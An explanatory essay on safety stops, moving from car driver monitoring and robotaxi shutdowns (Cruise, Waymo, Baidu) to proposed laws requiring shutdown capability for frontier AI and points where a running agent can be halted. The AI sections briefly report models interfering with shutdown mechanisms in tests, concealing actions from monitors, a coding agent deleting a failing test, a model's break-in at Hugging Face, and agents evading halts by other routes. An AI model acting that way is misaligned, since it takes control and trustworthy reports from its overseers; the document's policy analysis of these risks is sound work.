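The update, which most cars received over the internet, made the warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers turned on Autosteer or used it away from motorways. Drivers who ignored the warnings had previously lost Autosteer only until the end of the trip, but after the update, repeated lapses could suspend it for about a week.

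On the day it closed the first investigation, NHTSA opened a second one into whether the remedy was adequate. It told Tesla in a letter that May that it had found 20 crashes in cars with the new software. It also objected that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. A safeguard that drivers can switch off in a menu is a soft stop, even if it was added through a recall.

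Twenty crashes do not show that the update failed. Showing that would require comparing crashes per mile with Autosteer on, before and after the update, on similar roads, and Tesla holds the data. A regulator negotiating this kind of remedy could require such figures as a condition of accepting it, but NHTSA had to ask for them after more people had crashed.

### How drivers adapt to being watched

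IIHS has tried the same approach with driver monitoring as with belt reminders. In March 2024 it published its first ratings of partial automation. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor the driver's eyes and hands, escalate its warnings quickly, slow the car if the driver does not respond, and lock the driver out for the rest of the trip. Of 14 systems, IIHS rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

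Publicity may work more slowly for driver monitoring than it did for seat-belt reminders. Carmakers can make a chime louder with a few lines of software, but they can't add a suitable camera to a car with a software update. They also sell driving assistance as a convenience, and monitoring may make it less pleasant to use.

In a study of how drivers learn, published by IIHS in September 2024, fourteen people who had not used Autopilot before each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings. About half the time, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the torque sensor to register. Because the sensor was meant to detect hands on the wheel, these warnings were false alarms, though the drivers may still have been looking elsewhere.

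Drivers usually responded to a warning within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Warnings escalated 64% less often in the last week than in the first. But cameras in the cars showed that drivers were looking away, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more often around the time of each warning. They had learned how to stop the warnings and went back to what they were doing sooner after each one ended, so the fall in escalations alone would be a misleading measure of success.

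Fourteen volunteers are too few to estimate how all Tesla owners behave, and the cars ran software from before the recall. The result still matters for regulators, because a company could truthfully report fewer escalated warnings while its drivers became less attentive. A better measure would sample where drivers look throughout the trip. In a companion study, 29 people drove a Volvo with a similar system for four weeks, and they too did more distracting things with the assistance on than without it.

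### Approval before sale in Europe and China

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and none of those standards covers how driver-assistance systems must monitor the driver's attention. NHTSA can act once it finds a defect, as it did with Tesla. In most other large markets, regulators check cars before they can be sold.

UN Regulation 171 came into force in September 2024. In countries that have adopted it, including Japan and the members of the European Union, it applies to cars with systems that control steering and speed under a driver's supervision. Carmakers don't have to offer such a system, but those that do must show an approval authority that the system monitors the driver. It has to warn a driver who looks away for more than about five seconds, escalate if the driver doesn't respond, and finally bring the car to a controlled stop. After repeated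 or prolonged inattention, the driver can't turn the system on again until they restart the car.

This is a required series of graded measures with a hard stop at the end. It sets deadlines for each step but leaves the choice of sensor largely to the carmaker. Drivers can learn to work around a fixed deadline, as they did with the torque sensor. Someone who glances up every four seconds never triggers a five-second limit. A system that also measures how much of the last half-minute the driver spent looking away is harder to evade this way.

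China moved towards a mandatory standard for driver assistance after a crash in March 2025 killed three students in a Xiaomi car that had been using such a system until seconds before the impact. In September 2025 the industry ministry published a draft, which it intended to apply to new models from January 2027. The draft proposed road and track tests of the system, monitoring of the driver's hands and eyes, and a lockout for drivers who do not respond.

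The advantage of these regimes is that a regulator should examine weak monitoring before it reaches two million cars. The disadvantages are that they cause delay and can make an approved design hard to change. The American approach let Tesla improve its warnings for most of its fleet within weeks, but only after more than two years of investigation.

### A detector for drunk drivers

Congress has meanwhile ordered something closer to the 1974 interlock. Under Section 24220 of the November 2021 infrastructure law, NHTSA must require new passenger cars to have technology that can detect an impaired driver and "prevent or limit" the car's operation. The technology must be passive, so the driver would not have to blow into a tube. It could measure alcohol in the air or through the skin, monitor how the person drives, or do both. Crashes involving drunk drivers kill more than 12,000 people a year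 in the United States, so even a partly effective device could save thousands.

Because sober drivers far outnumber drunk ones, even a small error rate can produce many false stops. Suppose, for illustration, that Americans make 600 million car trips a day, 400,000 of them with a driver over the limit. A detector that catches 90% of drunk drivers and wrongly flags one sober driver in a thousand would stop 360,000 drunk drivers and about 600,000 sober ones every day. Fewer than four in ten stops would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in ten thousand, false stops would fall to about 60,000 and about 86% of stops would be correct.

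Some of those false stops would strand people in bad weather or on the way to hospital, and a sensor that registers hand sanitiser or a drunk passenger as a drunk driver would produce the same error repeatedly. American courts already order breath-test interlocks for many people convicted of drunk driving. The same error rate does much less harm there, because a far larger share of those drivers will be drunk and the false stops affect only people who have already been convicted.

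Opponents call the mandate a government "kill switch". Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, has led attempts to withhold money for it, which the House rejected in November 2023 and again in January 2026. The law does not require a way for officials to turn off a car remotely, or any connection to the police. But a car that won't start because of its own sensor is still a hard stop, and the law gives the driver no right to override it. The law also does not say who may see the data. A rule could address both objections by keeping the readings in the car and allowing an emergency override that limits speed and records its use.

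The words "or limit" allow a graded design. A car could refuse to start only at a very high alcohol reading, and respond to weaker evidence by prompting the driver for a second test or restricting its speed. If it detected impairment while moving, it would need a controlled stop like the one in driver-assistance systems. But Kidd and Singer's participants had trouble with a speed limiter triggered by groceries, and impairment is much harder to detect than an unbuckled belt.

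The law required a final rule by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline. It had published only an advance notice, in January 2024, which asked for evidence on the technology and its error rates.

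## Driverless cars: when stopping is the hazard

An empty robotaxi, unlike a car with a driver-assistance system, has nobody to take over when its software cannot continue a trip, so it has to stop itself. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

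The minimal risk condition is the car's safe state. *Automated vehicles* (2026) sorts the triggers for entering it into faults, unexpected events, and reaching the edge of the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions the maker designed the car to handle.

A stopped car is an obstacle, unlike a robot arm, which is harmless once it stands still. According to *Automated vehicles*, stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe because other traffic is moving so much faster. Stopping in the lane is less dangerous on slower streets. On a motorway, the hard shoulder is usually the safest place to stop, but the car has to reach it while driving with the fault that made stopping necessary. The paper gives the example of a failing car that swerves left and stops somewhere more dangerous.

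Pulling over depends on working sensors and steering, so the cars that most need to stop may be the least able to do it well. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car which stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre. It might end up somewhere safe, but only by chance, as it might after any other movement.

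### The Cruise collision

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then moved to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise had programmed its cars either to pull over or to stay put after a collision. According to a recall document published by NHTSA, the choice depended on the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. Pulling over makes sense after a scraped door, when a stopped car would block traffic for no benefit.

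Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the collision. Before the woman was thrown, the car had correctly detected and tracked both her and the other vehicle, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The car then classified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes this to the software being wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have done better.

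The trigger and the brakes had both worked, and the car was briefly in a reasonably safe state. The failure was in the classification that selected the next action, and in a design that let that classification move the car out of the safe state.

How certain the software needed to be before moving the car depends on the harm each choice could cause. Let q be the chance that somebody is under the car, D the harm from driving over or dragging them, and B the extra harm from leaving the car in the lane. Moving is worthwhile only if q · D is less than B. If D is 10,000 times B, which is plausible on a city street at night, the car should move only when q is below one in 10,000. No classifier could credibly establish that after a collision with a pedestrian, so the car should wait until a person has looked. On a motorway B is much larger, and staying in the lane could be the wrong choice.

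### What the regulator was not told

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. Cruise reports that the department's reasons included that the company met with it the morning after the crash and did not disclose that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car stopped after hitting her.

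By the morning of that meeting, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Luu's notes on an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise also hired. Staff planned to disclose the dragging by playing the full video. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that they played it, or tried to, at several meetings, but transmission problems made it hard or impossible for regulators to see the pullover. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. The lawyers found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, though they had not interviewed any of the regulators.

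A stop order, like an automatic stop, depends on detecting the problem, and in this case detection relied largely on Cruise's own account. For three weeks, Cruise could keep running cars with the same post-collision logic.

California's current rules let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. They also require each car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but in the Cruise case the most important events came after the impact. The DMV can ask for later footage, but the recording requirement does not oblige a company to keep it.

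### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. Many of them stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

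Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes also sent a confirmation request to a remote assistant, who can advise a car but does not drive it. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers.

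GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* reports the findings of Fast Company's review of San Francisco's records. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, and people had to remove about 60 of them by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another held up firefighters for several minutes on their way to the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line.

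A queue like this can grow suddenly. Suppose 1,000 cars share 70 remote assistants, about the number Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) gives for the company, and each request takes an assistant one minute to answer. On an ordinary day, each moving car might send one request every 100 minutes, so about ten cars would be waiting at any time. In a blackout, each might send one every ten minutes. With all 1,000 cars moving, that would be 100 requests a minute, but the assistants could answer only 70. The queue would grow until only 700 cars were still moving and the other 300 were stopped in the street.

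| Invented example, 1,000 cars | Cars standing at any time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one request per car every 100 minutes | About 10 |
| Blackout, one request every 10 minutes | 300 |
| Blackout with twice as many assistants | About 90 |
| Blackout with half as many requests | About 50 |

The example is optimistic because it assumes that a car can leave as soon as an assistant answers. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so an assistant who handles each car separately may clear one that is still blocked.

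Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. In the example, halving them helps more than doubling the staff. The company began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders.

The update also removes some human checks, so a car could proceed when it should wait. How much this reduces safety depends on how good the checks were. Blasting News describes a case, reported by federal accident investigators, in which a remote assistant told a Waymo car to pass a school bus that was flashing its warning lights.

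Waymo also suspended its service during the blackout after the mayor demanded it, according to GSMinfo. The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. This stop was better than the one the cars had made by themselves because the company specified where they should wait and spread out their return.

### Fleets that stopped in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, although the traffic lights were working. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and blamed a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more.

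Police reported no injuries. The passengers could open the doors, but GDN Online reports that some hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that one passenger was on an elevated section of a ring road, and mentions online videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. A passenger stopped on a road like that may be in danger whether they stay in the car or get out.

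A long stop can also disable a working car by draining its battery, leaving it unable to drive away when instructed. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday.

Public employees often have to deal with the stopped cars. At a city hearing in March, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, objected that first responders were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. Blasting News counts at least six times when police or firefighters had to move Waymo cars. In one case, a highway patrol officer drove a car away from a roadside fire about 30 minutes after the call for help.

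### California's rules

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. To get a permit, a company must describe how its car will come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure, including how it will move a safe distance from traffic lanes "to the extent practicable". The company must also explain what happens if the car loses its communication link, a question the Wuhan failure made more pressing.

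California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* adds graded measures. The first three in the table took effect on 1 July 2026.

| Measure | Who starts it | What follows | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | Police, firefighters or other responders | Remote staff can immobilise the car, move it as directed or let the responder move it | Staff must answer within 30 seconds |
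| Emergency geofencing message | Emergency official | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area | Two minutes to issue the direction |
| Notice of noncompliance | Police officer who sees an alleged traffic violation | The company forwards the notice to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |
| Restriction | DMV | Fewer cars, a smaller area, shorter hours or a person on board | Immediate if there is an imminent hazard |
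| Suspension | DMV | The company stops deploying the affected cars | 30 days' notice, or immediate in listed cases |

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces that cars already in the area must leave it, but the two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. A company could therefore send the message in 90 seconds and meet the deadline while its cars stood in gridlock for an hour. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department changed its definition of an avoidance area after commenters objected that the draft went further than the statute.

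The notices give the DMV evidence that doesn't come only from the company, which it lacked in the Cruise case. The section on notices sets no fine, but an officer's report can lead the department to demand data, and a company that fails to respond can lose its permit. Companies must also report quarterly how often their driverless cars became immobilised.

The restrictions let the DMV reduce a problem without ending the service. If a fleet operates well on ordinary days but badly in blackouts, the department could limit how many of its cars run in one district. It can act immediately only if it finds an imminent hazard, which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury. Cars blocking a street might not meet that definition until they delay an ambulance.

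Germany, which amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles, gives more attention to what happens after the stop. Its definition of the minimal risk condition requires the car to stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to deactivate the car. After the car stops itself, the supervisor must promptly contact the passengers and take steps to protect traffic. California's 30-second limit for answering responders is easier to audit than a duty to act promptly. But California's deployment article sets no maximum time for clearing a stopped car from the road or for answering the car's requests for help.

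### What a duty to stop leaves open

The cars in Wuhan, and those in San Francisco for much of the blackout, would have complied with a law that required only that a driverless car stop when it could not continue. Such a law would not have specified where the cars should stop, for how long, or what should happen if hundreds stopped at once. A law that always required cars to clear the lane could have encouraged the movement that injured the woman in San Francisco.

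One robotaxi stopped at a junction with dark traffic signals delays other drivers by a minute or two, but seven on the same street can block an ambulance. The earlier comparison between hard stops and graded measures treated the harm from each stop as fixed, but in a fleet it increases with the number of cars already stopped. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark signals, but their mistakes vary, whereas cars with the same software tend to respond to the same conditions in the same way.

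There is still a good argument for stopping. A car outside its tested conditions may make errors nobody anticipated, while other drivers can see a stationary car with flashing lights and steer round it. Continuing to drive can also be dangerous. The Cruise car did some of its worst damage when it moved again after stopping, and earlier in the month of the blackout, Waymo issued a recall because some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. In Wuhan, at least 100 cars stopped in traffic, and police reported no injuries.

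None of this evidence shows whether stopping is safer than driving on. The Wuhan police report covers one night, and those cars may have been unable to continue. A proper comparison would need injury rates for similar cars that stopped and cars that kept driving in similar conditions, with separate rates for fast and slow roads. It would also have to count patients whose ambulance arrived late, who do not appear in crash statistics. California's quarterly reports will help count the stops but not the injuries the stops prevented.

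On present evidence, halting is a sensible default for a single car on a slow street, especially after it has hit somebody. It is harder to defend on a fast road or for a whole fleet. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could disable traffic lights and mobile networks together, leaving cars unable to send their requests. A useful test would use the largest fleet a company plans to run, since Waymo's confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages.

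## Laws that would require a shutdown capability for frontier models

When Waymo suspended service during the San Francisco blackout, it could tell all its cars to pull over because it ran the whole fleet. A frontier model, by contrast, may be running inside thousands of other companies' products, and few countries have a law that requires its developer to be able to halt it or specifies which official could order a halt. Since 2024, legislators have proposed requiring developers to maintain a shutdown capability and giving officials the power to issue stop orders. A company required only to maintain the capability would still decide whether to use it, and a stop order may be impossible to carry out if no such capability exists.

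Perez's review of AI incidents found 632 in which nobody stopped the system because either the legal authority or the technical means to do so was missing. Authority was missing in 506 of them and the technical means in 126. Among agents and other highly autonomous systems, however, the technical means were missing in 30 cases and authority in only 5. This is only weak evidence that a duty to build in a shutdown capability matters more for agents than for other AI, because the autonomous group is small and includes vehicles and robots. Two language models also did most of the coding, and a coding rule decided in advance that deepfakes would count as cases of missing legal authority.

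### California's vetoed bill

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the capability "to promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training run, the operation of the model and that of every modified copy the developer controlled, such as a version adapted for legal research. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances.

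SB 1047 would have required developers to have a hard stop for their models and to describe in advance when they would use it. It let developers choose those conditions, much as financial regulators let banks choose their own order limits.

Under the bill, a developer carrying out a shutdown also had to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a power grid whose operator relied on the model. The bill set no threshold for how much disruption would justify leaving a dangerous model running.

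Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. These objections are to the bill's threshold and would apply to any safety duty that used it, so they aren't reasons to reject a shutdown capability in particular.

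### Europe's stop button

While California debated SB 1047, the European Union adopted its AI Act, whose requirements take effect in stages. Article 14(4)(e) covers high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. A person overseeing one must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state", a term the Act does not define.

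Suppose a bank uses such a system to assess loan applications. The company that supplies it (the "provider" under the Act) must build in the stop. The bank, as the deployer, must assign someone to oversee the system. If the bank has reason to consider that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also suspend its own use, though other banks can keep using the system.

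The trigger depends on the bank's judgement, but the bank usually can't inspect the model, and the provider wrote the instructions. The human overseer may not help much either. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight, which concluded that the policies rely on checks people cannot perform. People tend to defer to a machine, and they become less vigilant when they rarely need to intervene.

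No public authority may press the stop button or order anyone else to press it. A national authority can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within 15 working days at most, and can act itself if the company does not. That deadline may be fast enough for a biased hiring tool but is much too slow for an agent that can empty an account in minutes.

The Act can also move the duty to stop a system away from the company best able to stop it. If a software firm puts its own name on a high-risk system that another company built, the software firm becomes the provider, even though the original company may still run the underlying model. The original company must cooperate with the new provider, but the Act ties this cooperation mainly to checks that the system meets the rules.

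A separate power covers frontier models. Article 93 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers, withdrawing it would work much like a shutdown. The Commission could order a restriction instead, so this power is graded too.

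### Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for an "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency may ask a company that develops, uses or provides an intelligent information service to activate it when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could make a binding request to a company that has no means of carrying it out.

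A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The law mentions emergency shutdown once, in a clause on funding research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026. Under Article 12, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system and notifying the authorities. Government agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary. The authorities can order a halt to systems that were in use before the law took effect if they pose a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

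Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in the national laws he examined. Of the forty instruments in his survey, only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws have binding provisions for stopping a system in operation. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require a shutdown capability and let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), order its use.

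The bill would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. Changes in those prices could therefore change which models are covered. If prices halved, a training run that would cost $150 million today would cost $75 million, and the model could fall outside the definition without becoming any less dangerous. The Secretary would have to update the definition every year and could correct for this.

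A company would have to comply if it offered a covered system to others, for example through a hosted service, and if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. This includes companies that build products on someone else's model, but the bill has no rule for counting revenue when the model is only one part of a product. A company that trained a dangerous model but didn't offer a covered system to others would not have to comply.

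Covered companies would need the technical means to do four things:

- stop the model from producing outputs
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

Three of these powers can halt a model for everyone. The power to suspend a pattern of use is much narrower. If criminals were using a model to attack water companies, for example, the developer could block that kind of request and keep serving other customers.

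The bill also describes a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. Its measures include slowing the model's output, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The measures would have to match how severe and immediate the risk was, and any action the Secretary ordered would also have to be proportionate. Despite its name, the bill mostly describes graded safeguards, with a hard stop as the most severe measure.

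But the graded part of the bill is less certain than its supporters suggest. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill would require the ability to throttle a system and establish a graduated framework. The bill's text requires only the four capabilities in the list above and tells the Secretary to "consider" the framework. The Secretary could consider and reject it, and a company might then have no quick way to respond to an order except to switch off everything.

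The bill does not define "shut down", whereas SB 1047 listed what a full shutdown had to cover. It also does not expressly require companies to test their shutdown capability, and without regular drills, a company might discover only in an emergency that its shutdown did not work. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, due 180 days after enactment, but the binding rules would be due after 90 days.

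### When the Secretary could order a stop

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
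- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The list includes interference and concealment because some models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests. The damage threshold is high, but the definition of loss of control could cover minor faults. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over something so small, but the Secretary would decide what was proportionate.

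The definition may also be too narrow for the events that prompted the bill. Lieu's office cites the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. But the bill excludes anything within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the break-in began during an internal evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended once the activity left the test environment, but the bill should make this clear. The Anthropic case probably would not qualify. By Anthropic's account, the government acted after researchers found a way round one model's safeguards, and nobody had shown that the model was out of control or had caused a disaster.

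A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another technical review, and report to Congress. Verification is one of the bill's best features, because a company might sincerely report that a model was off while a copy was still running.

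The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days of the request, it would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for the order and no conditions for restarting the model.

Companies could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the larger fine would cost about 15 days of revenue for each day of disobedience. A company earning $40 billion a year from its models would take in about $110 million a day, so the same fine would cost it less than a fifth of its daily revenue. For such a company, the government's power to ask a court to intervene might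 be a stronger threat than the fine.

Under another clause, a technical defect that leads to a violation would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a late report or a faulty log. Read literally, though, the clause would also excuse a company whose shutdown failed during an emergency, provided that it repaired the fault in that time. An amendment could exclude the shutdown capability and emergency orders from this clause.

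### The FRONTIER Act

On the same day, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a broader bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it would not require an incident to have happened first.

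The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have acted in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. This definition is much harder to meet than the other bill's definition of loss of control, but it allows the government to act before anyone dies.

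A provisional order could last up to 45 days and would need only preliminary grounds. A final order would require a full finding of imminent catastrophic risk and could last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Each order would have to specify what the company could do to remove the risk and when the government would lift the restrictions.

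The orders could also stop a developer from training a model or using it internally. This matters because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it. The AI Kill Switch Act does not cover training, and it is unclear whether it covers internal use.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must developers be able to shut down?** | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
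| **Who decides to stop?** | Developer | Developer or Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| **Trigger for a government order** | None | An incident that has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Can the order stop training?** | No order, but the developer's shutdown had to cover it | No | Yes |
| **Duration** | Not set | Not set | Up to 45 days, then up to 90, renewable |
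| **Does the government check compliance with an order?** | Not applicable | Yes | Not expressly |
| **Maximum fine for disobeying an order** | Not applicable | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The two bills complement each other. The FRONTIER Act would allow earlier action and limit how long an order could last, but a company could receive an order it had never prepared to carry out. The AI Kill Switch Act would require that preparation. However, unless another law expressly provided otherwise, the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the government's only way to restrict frontier models because of imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress would have to reconcile the bills if it wanted both.

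Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early October 2026. Perez reports that the AI Kill Switch Act had gone to a House subcommittee and that Moran was its only cosponsor. LegiScan's September record lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees in July.

### Six places to halt an agent

Both bills focus on the developer and its model, but the program that carries out an agent's actions often runs on another company's servers. Perez identifies six places where somebody could halt a running agent, but some of the agent's work can continue after a halt at any one of them.

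| Where to halt it | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Instructions the model has already given |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The same task by another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Company using the agent or its cloud provider | A new copy of the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model developer | The agent's program and requests it has already sent |
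| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Work on chips already in use, because export rules cover only their purchase |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems |

An AI agent that buys equipment for a hospital might start ordering thousands of unnecessary ventilators. If the developer stops the model, the agent's software may still send orders it has already prepared. If the hospital blocks the supplier's website, the software may order by email instead. The hospital can shut down its own server, but a scheduled job could restart the software on another one. Cutting the power stops the local machines but may destroy the records of which orders went out. None of these measures cancels an order that a supplier has already accepted.

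Shutting down the model's servers can affect everyone who uses the model, rather than just one customer, so it makes sense to start with the hospital's connections and server and halt the model only if the same fault is appearing elsewhere. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor SB 1047 specifies an order for its measures. Perez found no law in force that covers the processors, the power supply or the servers running a deployment, and none that provides for halting an agent in several places at once.

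Coordinating several companies is difficult without a legal duty. When the Conficker worm spread across the internet from November 2008, security firms, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. A participant later said the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would quit. Perez proposes an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every company needed to carry out a stop. He would also give a public agency emergency power over infrastructure such as computing providers and model-hosting services.

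Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their permission to run. These processors could stop even if an agent had taken over the software on the machine. But a lost connection or a licensing mistake could halt harmless work in many data centres at once. Less frequent renewals would reduce that risk but let a dangerous system run for longer.

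A delay may be better than a faster stop for actions that nobody can undo. Perez suggests holding some payments before they settle and keeping deleted files recoverable for a time. In the hospital example, a one-hour hold on unusually large orders would let a person cancel the ventilator order even if every attempt to halt the agent had failed.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. The developer can later stop offering the model but can't halt copies on other people's computers. SB 1047 allowed for this limit by covering only derivatives that the developer controlled.

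The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service, a programming interface or "other similar mechanism". It is unclear whether a download counts. Even if it does, a company that gives its model away may earn too little from it to reach the revenue threshold. The Secretary would have to consider how developers release their weights when updating the definitions, but a broader definition would not let developers recall copies.

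FRONTIER Act orders would apply by default to modified versions of a restricted model. The government could enforce them against a few large hosting companies, which it can identify, but not against thousands of private users in many countries. Perez notes that none of the instruments he surveyed addresses the online hubs that distribute models. An order to remove a model from a hub would slow its spread, but copies already downloaded would keep running.

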